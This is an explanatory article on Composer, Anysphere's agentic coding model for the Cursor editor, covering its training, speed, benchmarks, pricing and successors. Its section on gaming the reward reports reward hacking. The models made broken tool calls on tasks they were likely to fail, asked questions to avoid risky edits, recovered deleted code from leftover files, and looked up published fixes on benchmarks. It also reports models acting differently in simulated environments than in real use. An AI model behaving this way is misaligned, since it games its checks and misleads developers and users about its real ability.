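# Composer, the coding model Anysphere released with Cursor 2.0

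## What Composer is and where it came from

Composer is an agentic coding model, meaning a language model that works through a programming task by itself, reading files, editing them and running commands over many steps. Anysphere, a San Francisco startup, released it on 29 October 2025 as part of version 2.0 of Cursor, its code editor. Three successors have followed, so a number is now needed to distinguish the original from them. The programmer Willison (2025) already called it "Composer 1" in *Composer* on the day it came out.

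Anysphere launched Cursor in 2023, and it quickly became popular with professional developers, according to Bloomberg's *AI Coding Leader Cursor Says New Agent Fields Tougher Tasks* (2025). In *Cursor introduces its coding model alongside multi-agent interface*, Axon (2025) describes the editor as similar to Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's widely used free editor, but with language models integrated much more deeply into the interface. By the time Anysphere released Composer, the company had a valuation of $9.9 billion and annual recurring revenue above $500 million, according to Artezio, a software vendor.

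Cursor 2.0 opened on a list of agents instead of the list of files that most code editors show. Each agent was a model working on a task, and Cursor said in its announcement that users could leave the details to the agents and go back to the files when they wanted to. Several agents could run at once. The Decoder reported a limit of eight on a single prompt, each in its own isolated copy of the code so that no agent overwrote another's work. Anysphere had found that giving several models the same problem and keeping the best answer improved results, especially on hard problems. Programmers now had many machine-written changes to read and test, so the release also added a quicker way to review changes and a built-in browser where an agent could test its work.

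The name Composer caused some confusion because it had belonged to a feature of the Cursor editor, a panel for requesting changes across several files, before Anysphere gave it to a model. A commenter on Product Hunt, a site for product launches, noted the change from a feature to a versioned product, but others missed it. *Composer 2.5* (2026), a machine-written news digest, presented one of the later models as an update to the editor's code-generation feature. The trade publication InfoQ (2025) credited the original model with coordinating other agents and remembering a project's past edits. But the editor, not the model, runs agents side by side, and neither of Anysphere's two launch posts mentions such a memory.

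### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a shop's monthly sales report leaves out sales from the last day of the month, and a programmer types that complaint into Cursor. The model has not seen the shop's code. It can only read and write text, so it depends on a harness, the software that gives a model instructions and tools and carries out its actions. The harness sends the model the complaint, some standing instructions and a description of each tool.

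The model's first output is a search request. Composer has one search tool for exact strings and another, semantic search, that finds passages by meaning across the whole codebase. A query about the report's date range can therefore find a function with an unhelpful name like "period_bounds". The harness runs the search and adds the results to the conversation. The model then requests the file, which contains the fault. The code keeps sales made before the start of 31 March, when it should keep those made before the start of 1 April.

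The model writes an edit, which the harness applies to the file. The model then writes a small test, with a sale at 3 p.m. on 31 March, and a terminal command that runs all the project's tests. The new test passes, but an old one fails because the yearly report uses the same function and its code had been adding the missing day back in. The model corrects that code too and runs the tests again. Once they pass, it briefly summarizes what it changed.

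Anysphere trained Composer with tools of this kind, according to its research post, Cursor's *Composer*. It also reported that during training the model learned on its own to do things like run complicated searches and write and run tests.

A fix like this one takes perhaps eight exchanges between model and harness. Each time, the harness resends the whole conversation, with the instructions and tool descriptions at the front, as Anysphere described in a September 2026 entry in Releasebot's *Cursor Release Notes* (2026). Small delays add up over these exchanges, which is why the company emphasized speed.

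### Tokens, experts and the stages of training

Models read and write text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A tokenizer splits text into tokens, and each model family usually has its own. To write, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The waiting time therefore depends heavily on how many tokens a job needs and how fast the model produces them. A fix that needs 4,000 tokens of output takes 20 seconds at 200 tokens a second, about Composer's rate in the launch chart that The Decoder reprinted. At a quarter of that rate, it takes 80 seconds. Running tests takes additional time.

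Composer has a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design, which is one way to make a large model faster. An ordinary "dense" model uses every parameter to compute every token. An MoE model divides part of each layer into many sub-networks, called "experts". For each token, a small router scores the experts, only the few with the highest scores run, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score. If 4 of 64 experts run, that part of the layer does a sixteenth of the arithmetic that all 64 would need. This doesn't save memory, because the hardware has to hold every expert in case the next token needs it. Anysphere's launch post didn't give the number of experts or parameters in Composer.

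Training a model like this usually goes through two or three stages:

- **Pretraining** has the model predict the next token over an enormous body of text. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next: about 0.7 for a probability of one half, 4.6 for one in a hundred. Training adjusts the parameters to bring the average penalty down. The result is a base model.
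- **Continued pretraining** is more of the same exercise on chosen data, here mostly code. Some engineers call it mid-training.
- **Reinforcement learning (RL)** drops the prediction of existing text. The model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades each complete attempt (a "rollout"), and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely.

A company can avoid the high cost of pretraining a large model from scratch by starting with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and, within the licence, build on. Anysphere did this with Composer 2. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anysphere started with the open weights of Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, pretrained them further on a large dataset of code, and then applied RL in a simulated harness. For Composer 1, the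 company described only the RL.

### Why Anysphere wanted its own model

The motive that Anysphere gave was speed. It had already built a model called Tab, which guesses the next few lines as a programmer types, and a tool like that is useless if the suggestion arrives late. Cursor's research post drew the lesson that developers often want the smartest model "that can support interactive use", which may well not be the smartest one available. To find out whether the same held for agents, the company built a fast prototype, codenamed Cheetah, and offered it to users as a preview. Composer was meant as a smarter Cheetah. (Tab also makes the company's phrase "our first coding model" a little loose. Anysphere's Lee Robinson was more exact in a talk published by AI Engineer, where he called Composer "our first agent model".)

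Anysphere also had a commercial reason to build its own model, though the launch posts don't mention it. It charged subscribers for Cursor and paid other companies for the models they used. Semafor described Cursor as one of Anthropic's biggest customers. But Anthropic and OpenAI also have their own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which compete with Cursor. Anysphere therefore depended on models from two competitors, which could raise their prices or stop selling to it.

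In August 2026, SpaceX bought Anysphere, and two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor after 12 November. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended the deadline when the day came and dropped the plan on 2 December. OpenAI cited earlier contract disputes with Elon Musk's companies, so the episode is weak evidence of Anysphere's motives a year earlier. But it makes the risk of relying on outside suppliers hard to dismiss, and having its own model is the obvious way for Anysphere to reduce that risk.

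Anysphere claimed that Composer achieved frontier coding results at four times the speed of similar models. The first comment in leerob's Hacker News thread *Composer* (2025) harshly criticized how little the company had published, and raised both issues that people have disputed since. The first is whether anyone outside Anysphere could check the performance claims, which relied on CursorBench, an unreleased benchmark the company built from its own staff's coding requests. The second is whose base model Composer 1 used, since Anysphere did not disclose whether it had pretrained its own or started from someone else's.

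### Later versions, new owners and what remains

- **29 October 2025:** Anysphere releases Composer 1 with Cursor 2.0.
- **February 2026:** Composer 1.5 follows.
- **March 2026:** Anysphere releases Composer 2, and Moonshot publicly congratulates it on building on Kimi K2.5, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced.
- **April 2026:** SpaceX becomes a partner and obtains an option to buy the company, according to PYMNTS's *Cursor Brand Name May Not Survive SpaceX Acquisition*.
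- **18 May 2026:** Composer 2.5 comes out, on the same base as Composer 2 but with more RL, as ChatAI's *Cursor Unveils Composer 2.5 as AI Coding Tool Race Heats Up* (2026) reported.
- **14 August 2026:** SpaceX completes the purchase, for $60 billion.
- **30 November 2026:** SpaceX announces that Cursor is now Grok Build, a date given by Faisal (2026), in *Cursor Is Now Grok Build*.

The new name comes from Grok, the model family of Musk's company xAI, which SpaceX had absorbed in February. Grok has also replaced Composer as the model Cursor features most prominently. In July 2026 Anysphere and SpaceX's AI unit released Grok 4.5, which they had trained together. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026) recorded that on 8 July Cursor added a documentation page for Grok 4.5 and removed the pages for Composer 1.5 and Composer 2. Cursor's site menu still listed Composer in August but had dropped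 it by early November.

Composer 1 no longer seems to be available. In mid-November 2026, Cursor's *Available models* page listed Composer 2.5 as the only Composer model, alongside three versions of Grok. Users could select Composer 2.5 even on the free plan, and the page recommended it as the fast, cheap choice for interactive coding.

It is less clear whether Composer 2.5 survived the renaming. SpaceX promised that the editor and its agents would keep working as before, and Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, noted that Grok Build keeps Cursor's harness. But EconoTimes' *Grok Build Adds OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Models to Terminal Coding Agent* (2026) listed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Grok as the choices in the terminal version on 2 December, and did not mention Composer. The short news item may have left it out. Nobody had announced a withdrawal, and the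 company had said more than once that it would keep the model.

Anysphere had not released a Composer 3 by late November. In Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, it had promised more models of Composer 2.5's size, and a staff member repeated this in the Cursor forum thread *Please release Composer 3 soon* without naming a model or giving a date. One user there guessed that the work meant for Composer 3 had gone into Grok 4.5 instead. This is unconfirmed but plausible, since Anysphere called Composer 2.5 "our previous model" in the Grok 4.5 announcement.

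## How Anysphere trained it, and why it thinks the method works

Anysphere had far fewer chips than the large AI labs, but argued that training a model still made sense because Composer had less to learn. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, explained this in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. He compared a model to a storage drive, because its parameters can hold only a certain number of bits. A general model uses some of those bits for law, poetry and small talk, while Anysphere wants to use all of them for software engineering inside Cursor. A specialized model could then be smaller than a general model that does the job equally well, which would make it cheaper and faster to run.

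The other part of the argument concerns tools. Cassano said that some of Cursor's tools are hard to describe concisely in a prompt, but that a model can learn the best way to use them by practising. Robinson (2025) reported in *Building Cursor Composer* that Anysphere found some support for this. Semantic search helped basically every model in Cursor's harness, but most noticeably Composer, which had trained with that tool.

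Sonya Huang, Sequoia's interviewer, objected that companies used to build small models for code alone, and then much larger models trained on general text turned out to be better at coding too. AI researchers call this the "bitter lesson", after an essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods that exploit more computation tend to beat specialist ones. Cassano replied that the big labs also train on a lot of code, so their models are partly specialized themselves. He also denied that Anysphere was defying the lesson. He said it was scaling up its data, and that a model of fixed size can only absorb more code if it isn't storing other things.

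The second reply holds only if the model is full. Anysphere hasn't published an experiment that tests this by giving two copies of one base model equal training, one on code alone and the other on a broad mix. Its later choices also suggest a more modest claim. When it trained the larger Grok 4.5 with SpaceX's AI unit, it kept the data "deliberately broader" than Composer 2.5's, adding science problems and research papers. Robinson (2026) said in *Recursive Model Improvement* that after Composer 2.5 the team wanted a much bigger and more general model. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reported that the base had grown again since Grok 4.6, and advertised the new model for spreadsheets and presentations as well as code.

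This suggests that Anysphere saw specialization as a way to get more coding ability out of a model of a given size, but still wanted a bigger, broader model for the hardest work. It isn't an admission that specialization failed, since SpaceX had its own reasons to want a general model.

### One training step

Cassano said Composer 1 got its specialization mainly from RL. According to Cursor's launch post, a step of RL starts with a problem description and a codebase in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine where the model can't damage anything real. Anysphere instructs the model to produce the best response, which may be a code edit, a plan or an answer to a question. The model has the search, editing and terminal tools described earlier. Robinson said the model makes several attempts from the same starting point, and the training system scores them against each other.

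In the earlier example of the faulty sales report, one attempt might correct the date range, run the tests, notice that the yearly report has broken and repair that too. Another might make the same correction and stop. The first should score higher, and training then makes its whole sequence of actions a little more likely, including the decision to run the tests.

This may explain the habits that Anysphere called emergent. Besides the searching and testing mentioned earlier, the launch post lists fixing linter errors (a linter is a program that flags suspicious or untidy code). If attempts that include tests succeed more often, training can reinforce testing without rewarding it directly. Robinson also said that the model made too many edits early in training, some of them unnecessary, and later searched and read more before changing anything. The account is plausible, but Anysphere gave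 no before-and-after figures, and a base model trained on a lot of code will already have learned what a unit test is.

Anysphere rewarded some behaviour directly. It gave the model an incentive to choose tools efficiently and to run them in parallel where possible, for example by reading ten files at once. It also trained the model to avoid unnecessary responses and unsupported claims.

Anysphere has kept its scoring largely secret. When Huang asked Cassano what reward signal the team used, Cassano wouldn't say. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which ran the model during Composer 2's RL, said in general terms that the usual options are an automatic check, such as whether the code compiles, or a second language model acting as judge.

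### Hundreds of thousands of sandboxes

Training Composer 1 required hundreds of thousands of sandboxes running at the same time. To provide them, Anysphere adapted the system behind Background Agents, its existing product for running coding agents on virtual machines in the cloud. It had to rewrite the scheduler because customers start machines at all hours, while a training run needs a huge number at once.

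Full virtual machines take more effort than the lightweight containers common in toy RL projects. Cassano said the team used them because real software tasks need a realistic computer. The model needs a running database, for instance, to test a change to one. For Composer 2, each of Anysphere's clusters could start more than 500 machines a second. The team also kept a separate copy of Cursor's servers to train that model, so that tools like semantic search would respond as they do for customers.

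Attempts take very different amounts of time. In one, the model may read two files and finish, while in another it installs packages and makes hundreds of tool calls. If the training system waited for the slowest attempts, chips would sit idle, so Anysphere trained Composer 1 asynchronously. The model starts new attempts while the system is still learning from finished ones, but this means some attempts come from a slightly older version of the model. Dzhulgakov, speaking about Composer 2, thought asynchronous training might reduce learning quality by a few percent but gain far more in computing time. For that model, the team also loaded new parameters in the middle of attempts to keep them from falling too far behind the current version.

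An MoE model adds a subtler problem. One program runs the model to produce attempts, and another recomputes the same text to work out the update. Their arithmetic differs very slightly, because computers round decimal numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. The difference is usually harmless, but when a router is choosing 8 experts out of 384, to use Dzhulgakov's example, a difference in the fifth decimal place can swap one expert for another. Training would then adjust an expert that had contributed nothing to the attempt. To address this, the Composer 2 team recorded which experts ran in the first program and made the second use mostly the same ones.

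Composer 1's number format helped with training and speed. Models commonly store each number in 16 bits. Anysphere trained Composer in MXFP8, which uses 8 bits per number plus an 8-bit scale shared by each block of 32 numbers, for an average of 8.25 bits. The scale shifts the narrow range of an 8-bit number to fit the values in its block. Chips then move about half as much data, which makes the model faster because much of the time it needs to write a token goes to moving parameters out of memory.

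A developer can also train in 16 bits and round the parameters afterwards, but this introduces errors that the model wasn't trained to handle. Anysphere trained Composer with rounded numbers from the start, so it could serve the model in the fast format without converting it. The company had to write its own low-level chip code for this, which according to Cursor made the MoE layers 3.5 times faster and training as a whole 1.5 times faster.

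### Scoring attempts against each other

Anysphere didn't publish Composer 1's learning algorithm. The *Composer 2 Technical Report*, which Cursor's research team released in March 2026, describes Composer 2's. Composer 1 probably used a similar one, since Robinson described the same comparison of attempts from one starting point and also called the results "advantages".

If the model makes eight attempts at a task and two succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average reward is 0.25. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus that average, so each success gets +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training raises the probability of the tokens the model wrote in successful attempts and lowers the probability of those it wrote in failed attempts, in proportion to the advantages. When all eight attempts succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.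 This is a good reason to move on to harder tasks as the model improves, which the Composer 2 team did.

A widely used algorithm called GRPO then divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how spread out they are. The Composer 2 team left this step out. Suppose all eight attempts are correct, but one is slightly untidy and earns 0.99 while the others earn 1.00. The average is 0.99875, so the untidy attempt has a suitably small advantage of about −0.009. Dividing that by the standard deviation, about 0.0033, gives −2.65. If that attempt had failed completely and earned 0, the division would also have given −2.65, so GRPO's extra step would penalize a trivial fault as heavily as a total failure.

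The team also dropped a second GRPO step, which divides an attempt's effect by its length. With that step, a failed attempt of 20,000 tokens lowers the probability of each token only a tenth as much as a failed attempt of 2,000 tokens does. This weaker penalty for long failures would be a particular problem for Anysphere, which is selling speed.

Composer 2's reward also included a penalty for effort:

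C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1−q))

Here x is a weighted sum of the tokens the model writes, the tool output it reads, the number of tool calls and the number of turns. The constants k and q set the shape of the curve. The report doesn't give their values, but setting k = 1 and q = 0.5 as an illustration reduces the formula to 2(√(1+x) − 1). The first 3 units of effort then raise the penalty from 0 to 2, while units 97 to 99 raise it only from about 17.7 to 18.

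The penalty for extra steps is therefore larger on quick jobs than on long ones. A programmer who wants a one-line fix notices three unnecessary steps, but hardly anyone would notice them in a task with hundreds. The penalty also encourages parallel tool calls, since reading ten files in one turn adds less to x than reading them in ten turns. The team reported that Composer 2 learned to make parallel calls this way.

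### Long attempts and new solutions

Group scoring gives an entire attempt one grade. If the model makes one bad tool call among several hundred and still finishes the job, the good grade also reinforces the bad call. The problem gets worse as tasks get longer.

In May 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* described a partial remedy used in training that later model. For example, if the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the training system goes back to that point, inserts a hint listing the available tools, and computes how the hint changes the model's probabilities for its next tokens. It then trains the model to produce those probabilities without the hint. The correction applies only to that turn, while the ordinary reward still covers the whole attempt.

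During Composer 2's RL training, the model's average result rose, and so did its "best-of-K", the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds. The team took this as a sign that the model was reaching new solutions. Some researchers argue that RL mostly makes a model pick more reliably among solutions it could already find, which would raise the average but leave best-of-K flat.

I would expect some rise either way, because a model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has about an 8% chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries.

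If training only raises that 1% to 20%, the chance rises to 83% without the model learning any new kind of solution. A stronger test would use a very large K, so that even the untrained model's rare solutions would show up.

### Learning from live users

Simulated tasks leave out the person giving the instructions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Anysphere was also training Composer on its customers' responses. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain), the company had already done this with Tab, which handled over 400 million requests a day and learned from the suggestions that users accepted or rejected.

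In each round, Anysphere collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version and converts the users' reactions into rewards. It then updates the model and tests it for regressions before releasing it. A round takes about five hours, so users could get several new versions in a day. The speed matters because the data then comes from nearly the same model that is being trained.

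In live tests on Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and the post doesn't say how many users the tests covered. The measures are also imperfect, since an edit with a bug can stay in the code if nobody notices the bug.

Live training can't replace simulated training, because a real user's request produces only one attempt, so there is no group to compare, and a failed experiment annoys a customer. Cassano also pointed out that people have to be willing to use a model before it can learn from them.

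### Gaming the reward

RL reinforces whatever raises the score, whether or not the engineers wanted it. Jackson and colleagues described two cases from live training. In one, the team at first threw out examples with invalid tool calls, so a broken call carried no penalty. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The team fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

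The second example was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it learned to ask the user a question instead of making a risky edit. Sometimes a question is the right response, but the reward never pushed the model back towards editing. The editing rate would have fallen sharply if the team had not noticed the trend and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argued that real users make it harder for a model to get away with cheating, and that each attempt reveals a flaw to fix. That holds only if the reward matches what users want, and in both cases it didn't until someone fixed it.

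Composer 2 developed bad habits in simulated training too. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, it started writing long chains of reasoning in code comments, and sometimes used no tool except the terminal. The team added rewards to correct such behaviour when it appeared, and penalized the model for creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished.

Composer 2.5 found more elaborate tricks on harder tasks. In one type of task, an agent removes a feature from a working codebase and the model has to rebuild it until the tests pass. Composer 2.5 once found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered the signature of a deleted function. In another case it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. Both tricks sidestepped the purpose of the exercise, which was to teach the model to write the missing code. Cursor caught them with automated monitoring.

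Cassano also said that a model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and try tricks in the simulation that it wouldn't use in production. Cassano gave no figures and didn't say which version did this. If it happens often, good results in the simulation are weaker evidence that the model will behave well on a customer's computer, which helps explain why Anysphere worked so hard to make the simulated environment resemble the real one.

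Anysphere later documented a related problem in public coding tests. Naman Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an agent that couldn't reproduce a reported bug because the installed software was too new. The agent inferred that someone had already fixed the bug and searched for the fix. On one of the study's two benchmarks, Composer 2.5's score depended more on access to such published answers than any other model's did. An outside test by Superconductor provides weaker evidence of the same behavior. After the testers cut off the later project history, only Composer 2.5 and Cursor's automatic model setting tried to fetch more of it.

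## How good and how fast it was

At launch, Anysphere claimed in a research post that Composer achieved "frontier coding results" on the company's own benchmark and generated output four times as fast as similar models. It also said in the Cursor 2.0 announcement that Composer finished most turns in under 30 seconds. TechTalks' *Why Cursor’s custom coding LLM challenges AI giants* put its speed at 250 tokens a second, though the bar in the launch chart that The Decoder reprinted was closer to 200.

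Composer's "frontier" results were below those of the best models. Cursor's chart grouped unnamed rivals into four classes and showed the top score in each: fast models such as Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, open-weight models such as GLM 4.6, the best model available in July 2025, and the best available at launch, a class that included OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5. Composer scored about 60, and Cursor acknowledged in a footnote that GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 both outperformed it.

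In Cursor's launch thread on Hacker News, one commenter asked why the company had stopped training Composer when its training chart suggested that 50% more compute would close the gap. Sasha Rush, a Cursor researcher, replied that internal testing had convinced the team that the model was already useful.

### A test that only Anysphere could run

For the launch version of CursorBench, Anysphere paired each staff request with a hand-curated solution. The benchmark scored whether the agent's answer was correct and whether it followed the codebase's existing abstractions and good engineering practice. In the sales report example, an agent could fix the date range by pasting a second copy of the date code into the report. The tests would pass, but the answer should lose marks because a function already existed to do this.

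Anysphere later described where the tasks come from. According to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026), an internal tool called Cursor Blame traces finished code back to the request that produced it. The requests are often short. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* mentions one that consists of a stack trace (the list of function calls a program prints when it crashes) followed by the word "fix".

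The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives a fuller example. An engineer complains that a job was reported as failed after three attempts, although the second and third had succeeded, and points the agent to some code and the production logs. The logs contain warnings unrelated to the problem. The cause is a bug in a build tool, which had translated the code in a way that carried the error from the first attempt over into the later ones.

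CursorBench tasks differ a lot from those in SWE-bench, a family of public benchmarks built mostly from bug reports in open-source projects. In CursorBench-3, the edition Anysphere was using by March 2026, the median request is 390 characters long and the median solution changes 181 lines. In the two SWE-bench versions in the report's comparison, the median solution changes 7 to 10 lines.

None of this detail was public in October 2025. The Hacker News critics objected that the test was secret, that Cursor had grouped its rivals so nobody could see any one model's score, and that it had published no results on public benchmarks. Another commenter complained that the charts had no numbers on their axes. Rush pointed to the footnote on model classes and said that training progress was harder to report.

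Some people defended the secrecy. One argued that if Anysphere published the test, its tasks would end up in the training data of almost every model, and later scores would mean nothing. But the same person conceded that a company with a secret test can pick tasks that favour its own model, and saw no solution. Others thought benchmarks hardly mattered, because Anysphere could see thousands of users accept or reject the model's edits, and anyone in doubt could try Composer that day.

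The worry about leaks is well founded. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* notes that OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified after finding evidence that leading models could reproduce the official fixes from memory. But this worry doesn't justify everything Cursor withheld. The original critic replied that ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles, also keeps some questions private but publishes others so that people can see what it measures. SWE-bench names the models behind its results. Cursor could have published sample tasks and named scores without spoiling its test, and it did so in March 2026.

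The appeal to users is an even weaker defence of the launch claims. Cursor's record of accepted edits was as private as its benchmark, and programmers can learn from an afternoon with Composer whether it suits their work, but not whether it ranks near GPT-5. Another commenter asked why Cursor had published a benchmark if benchmarks meant so little. Someone who worked on high-security systems made the most practical suggestion, which was to follow that field's practice of giving independent evaluators all the data and having them replicate the results.

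CursorBench could favour Composer even if it was chosen honestly. Its tasks come from Anysphere's own engineers, and the models attempt them in Cursor's harness, with the tools Composer used in training. Anysphere also tracked CursorBench results while training Composer 2, and a team that keeps checking one test tends to make choices that improve its results on that test. Composer's paying users work in the same harness, so they do benefit from part of this advantage.

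### Four times faster at what?

The claim that Composer is four times as fast refers to how quickly it generates tokens. Cursor converted every model's output to Anthropic's token units before comparing speeds, which is fair because tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens. But a programmer waits for the whole job to finish, and part of that wait doesn't depend on the model.

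In the earlier example, a fix takes 20 seconds to write at Composer's speed and 80 seconds at a quarter of that speed. If searches and test runs add 30 seconds in either case, the totals are 50 and 110 seconds, and the speedup falls from 4 times to 2.2. With a test suite that takes two minutes, it falls to 1.4.

Mistakes can use up the rest of the time saved. If the fast model gets the job wrong and has to repeat all of it, including the 30 seconds of tool time, it takes 100 seconds in total, compared with 110 for a slower model that succeeds the first time. A third attempt would make the fast model slower overall. These totals exclude the time the programmer spends noticing the mistake and explaining it, which is usually longer than any of these waits.

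Early users disagreed along much the same lines. One commenter in Cursor's launch thread had given Composer and OpenAI's coding model, GPT-5 Codex, the same tasks, and said that Composer did everything better and that its speed made "a huge difference". Another, who planned with Claude and let Composer carry out the plan, called Composer the first model to combine speed with quality. A user who had liked Cheetah, the earlier prototype, said speed appealed to him because slow models kept him waiting so long that he got distracted.

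One programmer wrote that Sonnet 4.5 was about the lowest quality he would accept, because he spent his time "wrestling with it to get the right output", not waiting. He hadn't yet tried Composer, so he was commenting on speed in general. Of those who had tried Composer, one found that it sometimes followed rules less well than Sonnet 4.5, and another found that GPT-5 Codex did more research before starting a task.

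Rush thought a model needs a minimum of intelligence to be productive, and should then be made faster. The disagreement was about where that minimum lies, which seems to depend on how people work. People who watch and correct each edit can tolerate a fast model's errors because they see them within seconds, but those who hand over a long task and come back later gain little from speed and are set back by every mistake.

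### Outside trials and the launch price

Few people outside Anysphere tested Composer 1 systematically, partly because it was hard to do. Willison wrote on launch day that he couldn't find a way to call the model directly from his own software, as testers do with most models. He had to type his usual test request, for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, into Cursor's chat panel. The model responded quickly, but the bicycle in its drawing floated above the ground.

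The most elaborate attempt was *Cursor Composer-1 and Composer-1.5 Review 2026* (2026), by the software services company EPAM. Its reviewer built a small program that passed requests through Cursor's command-line version, then had the models play chess by retrieving the board and the legal moves and choosing a move. Sonnet 4.5 performed about the same through this route as when called directly, which suggests the workaround was sound.

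Composer 1 did badly at chess. It often dropped out of games early, tried to alter the board itself despite being in read-only mode, and ended with a rating near zero. Composer 1.5 consistently beat opponents that moved at random, which Composer 1 had not done. Chess is a poor measure of coding ability, and the read-only mode put a model trained to edit files at a disadvantage. The reviewer's other test, a question about a known codebase, is more relevant. Composer 1 explored too widely and gave no usable answer, while GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model, gave a mostly complete one. In daily use, the reviewer still found Composer 1 very fast and good for prototypes, but prone to drift after 15 to 20 turns.

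Shrijal (2025), in *Cursor Composer 1 vs Claude 4.5 Sonnet*, judged Composer 1 more favorably. When Shrijal asked both models to build the same simple agent, Composer 1 produced the more complete version and finished faster. This is limited evidence, since it comes from one task on a software vendor's blog, but it shows that Composer 1 could beat a model that Anysphere itself ranked higher.

Composer 1 launched at $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-5, according to a commenter in Cursor's launch thread who looked up the price in the documentation. EPAM later gave $6 for output, but the launch-day figure is better evidence of the launch price. Customers therefore paid GPT-5's price per token for a model that Anysphere ranked below GPT-5, and got speed in return. Composer 1.5 cost more, at $3.50 and $17.50 according to VentureBeat. Composer 2 was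 the first cheap version, at $0.50 and $2.50.

### The scores published in March 2026

Anysphere first published Composer 1's scores on public benchmarks when it released Composer 2, five months after launching Composer 1. The table shows these scores alongside those of some other models in the *Composer 2 Technical Report*. SWE-bench Multilingual tests bug fixing in several programming languages, and Terminal-Bench tests a wide range of command-line tasks. All figures are percentages.

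| Model | CursorBench-3 | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Kimi K2.5, unmodified | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (high effort) | 48.4 | 73.8 | 52.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.5 | 68.3 | 60.5 |

These runs used Cursor's harness, except for Opus 4.5's Terminal-Bench run, which used Anthropic's. The harness affects scores. Moonshot reported 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, 8 points more than Anysphere measured.

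Composer 1's score fell from about 60 at launch to 38.0, but Anysphere had made the test harder, so the drop doesn't mean the model got worse. The median task in CursorBench-3 is more than twice the size of the median task in the first edition. We can't use the table to check the launch ranking, because it doesn't include GPT-5 or Sonnet 4.5. Still, Composer 1 was no longer at the frontier by Christmas. Its nearest contemporaries in the table, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, came out within about six weeks of it and beat it by 10 and 18 points on CursorBench-3 and by at least 11 on each public test.

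Composer 1 scored 2 points higher than Kimi K2.5 on CursorBench-3, Anysphere's own test, but 8 points lower on SWE-bench Multilingual and 7 lower on Terminal-Bench, which are both public. Kimi K2.5 came out about three months later, which may explain its lead on the public tests but not why Composer 1 did better on Anysphere's. The pattern was similar when Composer 1.5 was compared with GLM-5, another Chinese open-weight model. Composer 1.5 was slightly ahead on CursorBench-3, slightly behind on SWE-bench Multilingual and 12 points behind on Terminal-Bench.

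Anysphere would say that public tests miss what matters in real work, where requests are vague and changes are large. The other explanation is that CursorBench favours models trained in Cursor. Both may be true, and these scores can't show how much each contributes. To find out, somebody would need to run the same models on equally vague tasks from another company's code.

The makers of Next.js, a popular web framework, independently tested Composer 2 but not Composer 1. Their *Agent Evals* counts a task as solved if any of four attempts passes. On 6 April 2026, Composer 2 solved 57% of the tasks, Sonnet 4.5 36% and Kimi K2.5 18%. So Anysphere's extra training had greatly improved on Kimi K2.5 outside CursorBench too, at least for this kind of work.

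### Composer 2.5 and the figures since

Composer's reputation for quality outside Anysphere dates mainly from Composer 2.5. In *Cursor's Composer 2.5* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, gave it 62 on an index of three coding benchmarks, up from 48 for Composer 2. Only Claude Opus 4.7 (66) and GPT-5.5 (65) scored higher, both at higher-effort settings. The firm said this put Composer among the leading coding models, which hadn't been clear for earlier releases.

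Composer 2.5 stood out more for its cost than its rank, averaging $0.07 a task, against $4.10 for Opus 4.7 and $4.82 for GPT-5.5. Its faster variant, the default in Cursor, cost $0.44 and cut the average time from 9.3 minutes to 6.7, or about 14 cents for each minute saved. EPAM assumed in its review that a developer costs $75 an hour, or $1.25 a minute. At that rate, the faster variant is easily worth the extra cost, but only if someone is waiting for the result.

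Nearly all of the improvement over Composer 2 came from one of the three benchmarks, a set of hard bug-fixing and feature tasks where the score rose from 12% to 47%. The other two scores rose by 2 and 3 points. A gain this concentrated deserves some caution, since Jain found that Composer 2.5 depended heavily on published answers in one public coding test. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* shows that the firm has since replaced or updated the index's components, so the 62 isn't comparable with current scores.

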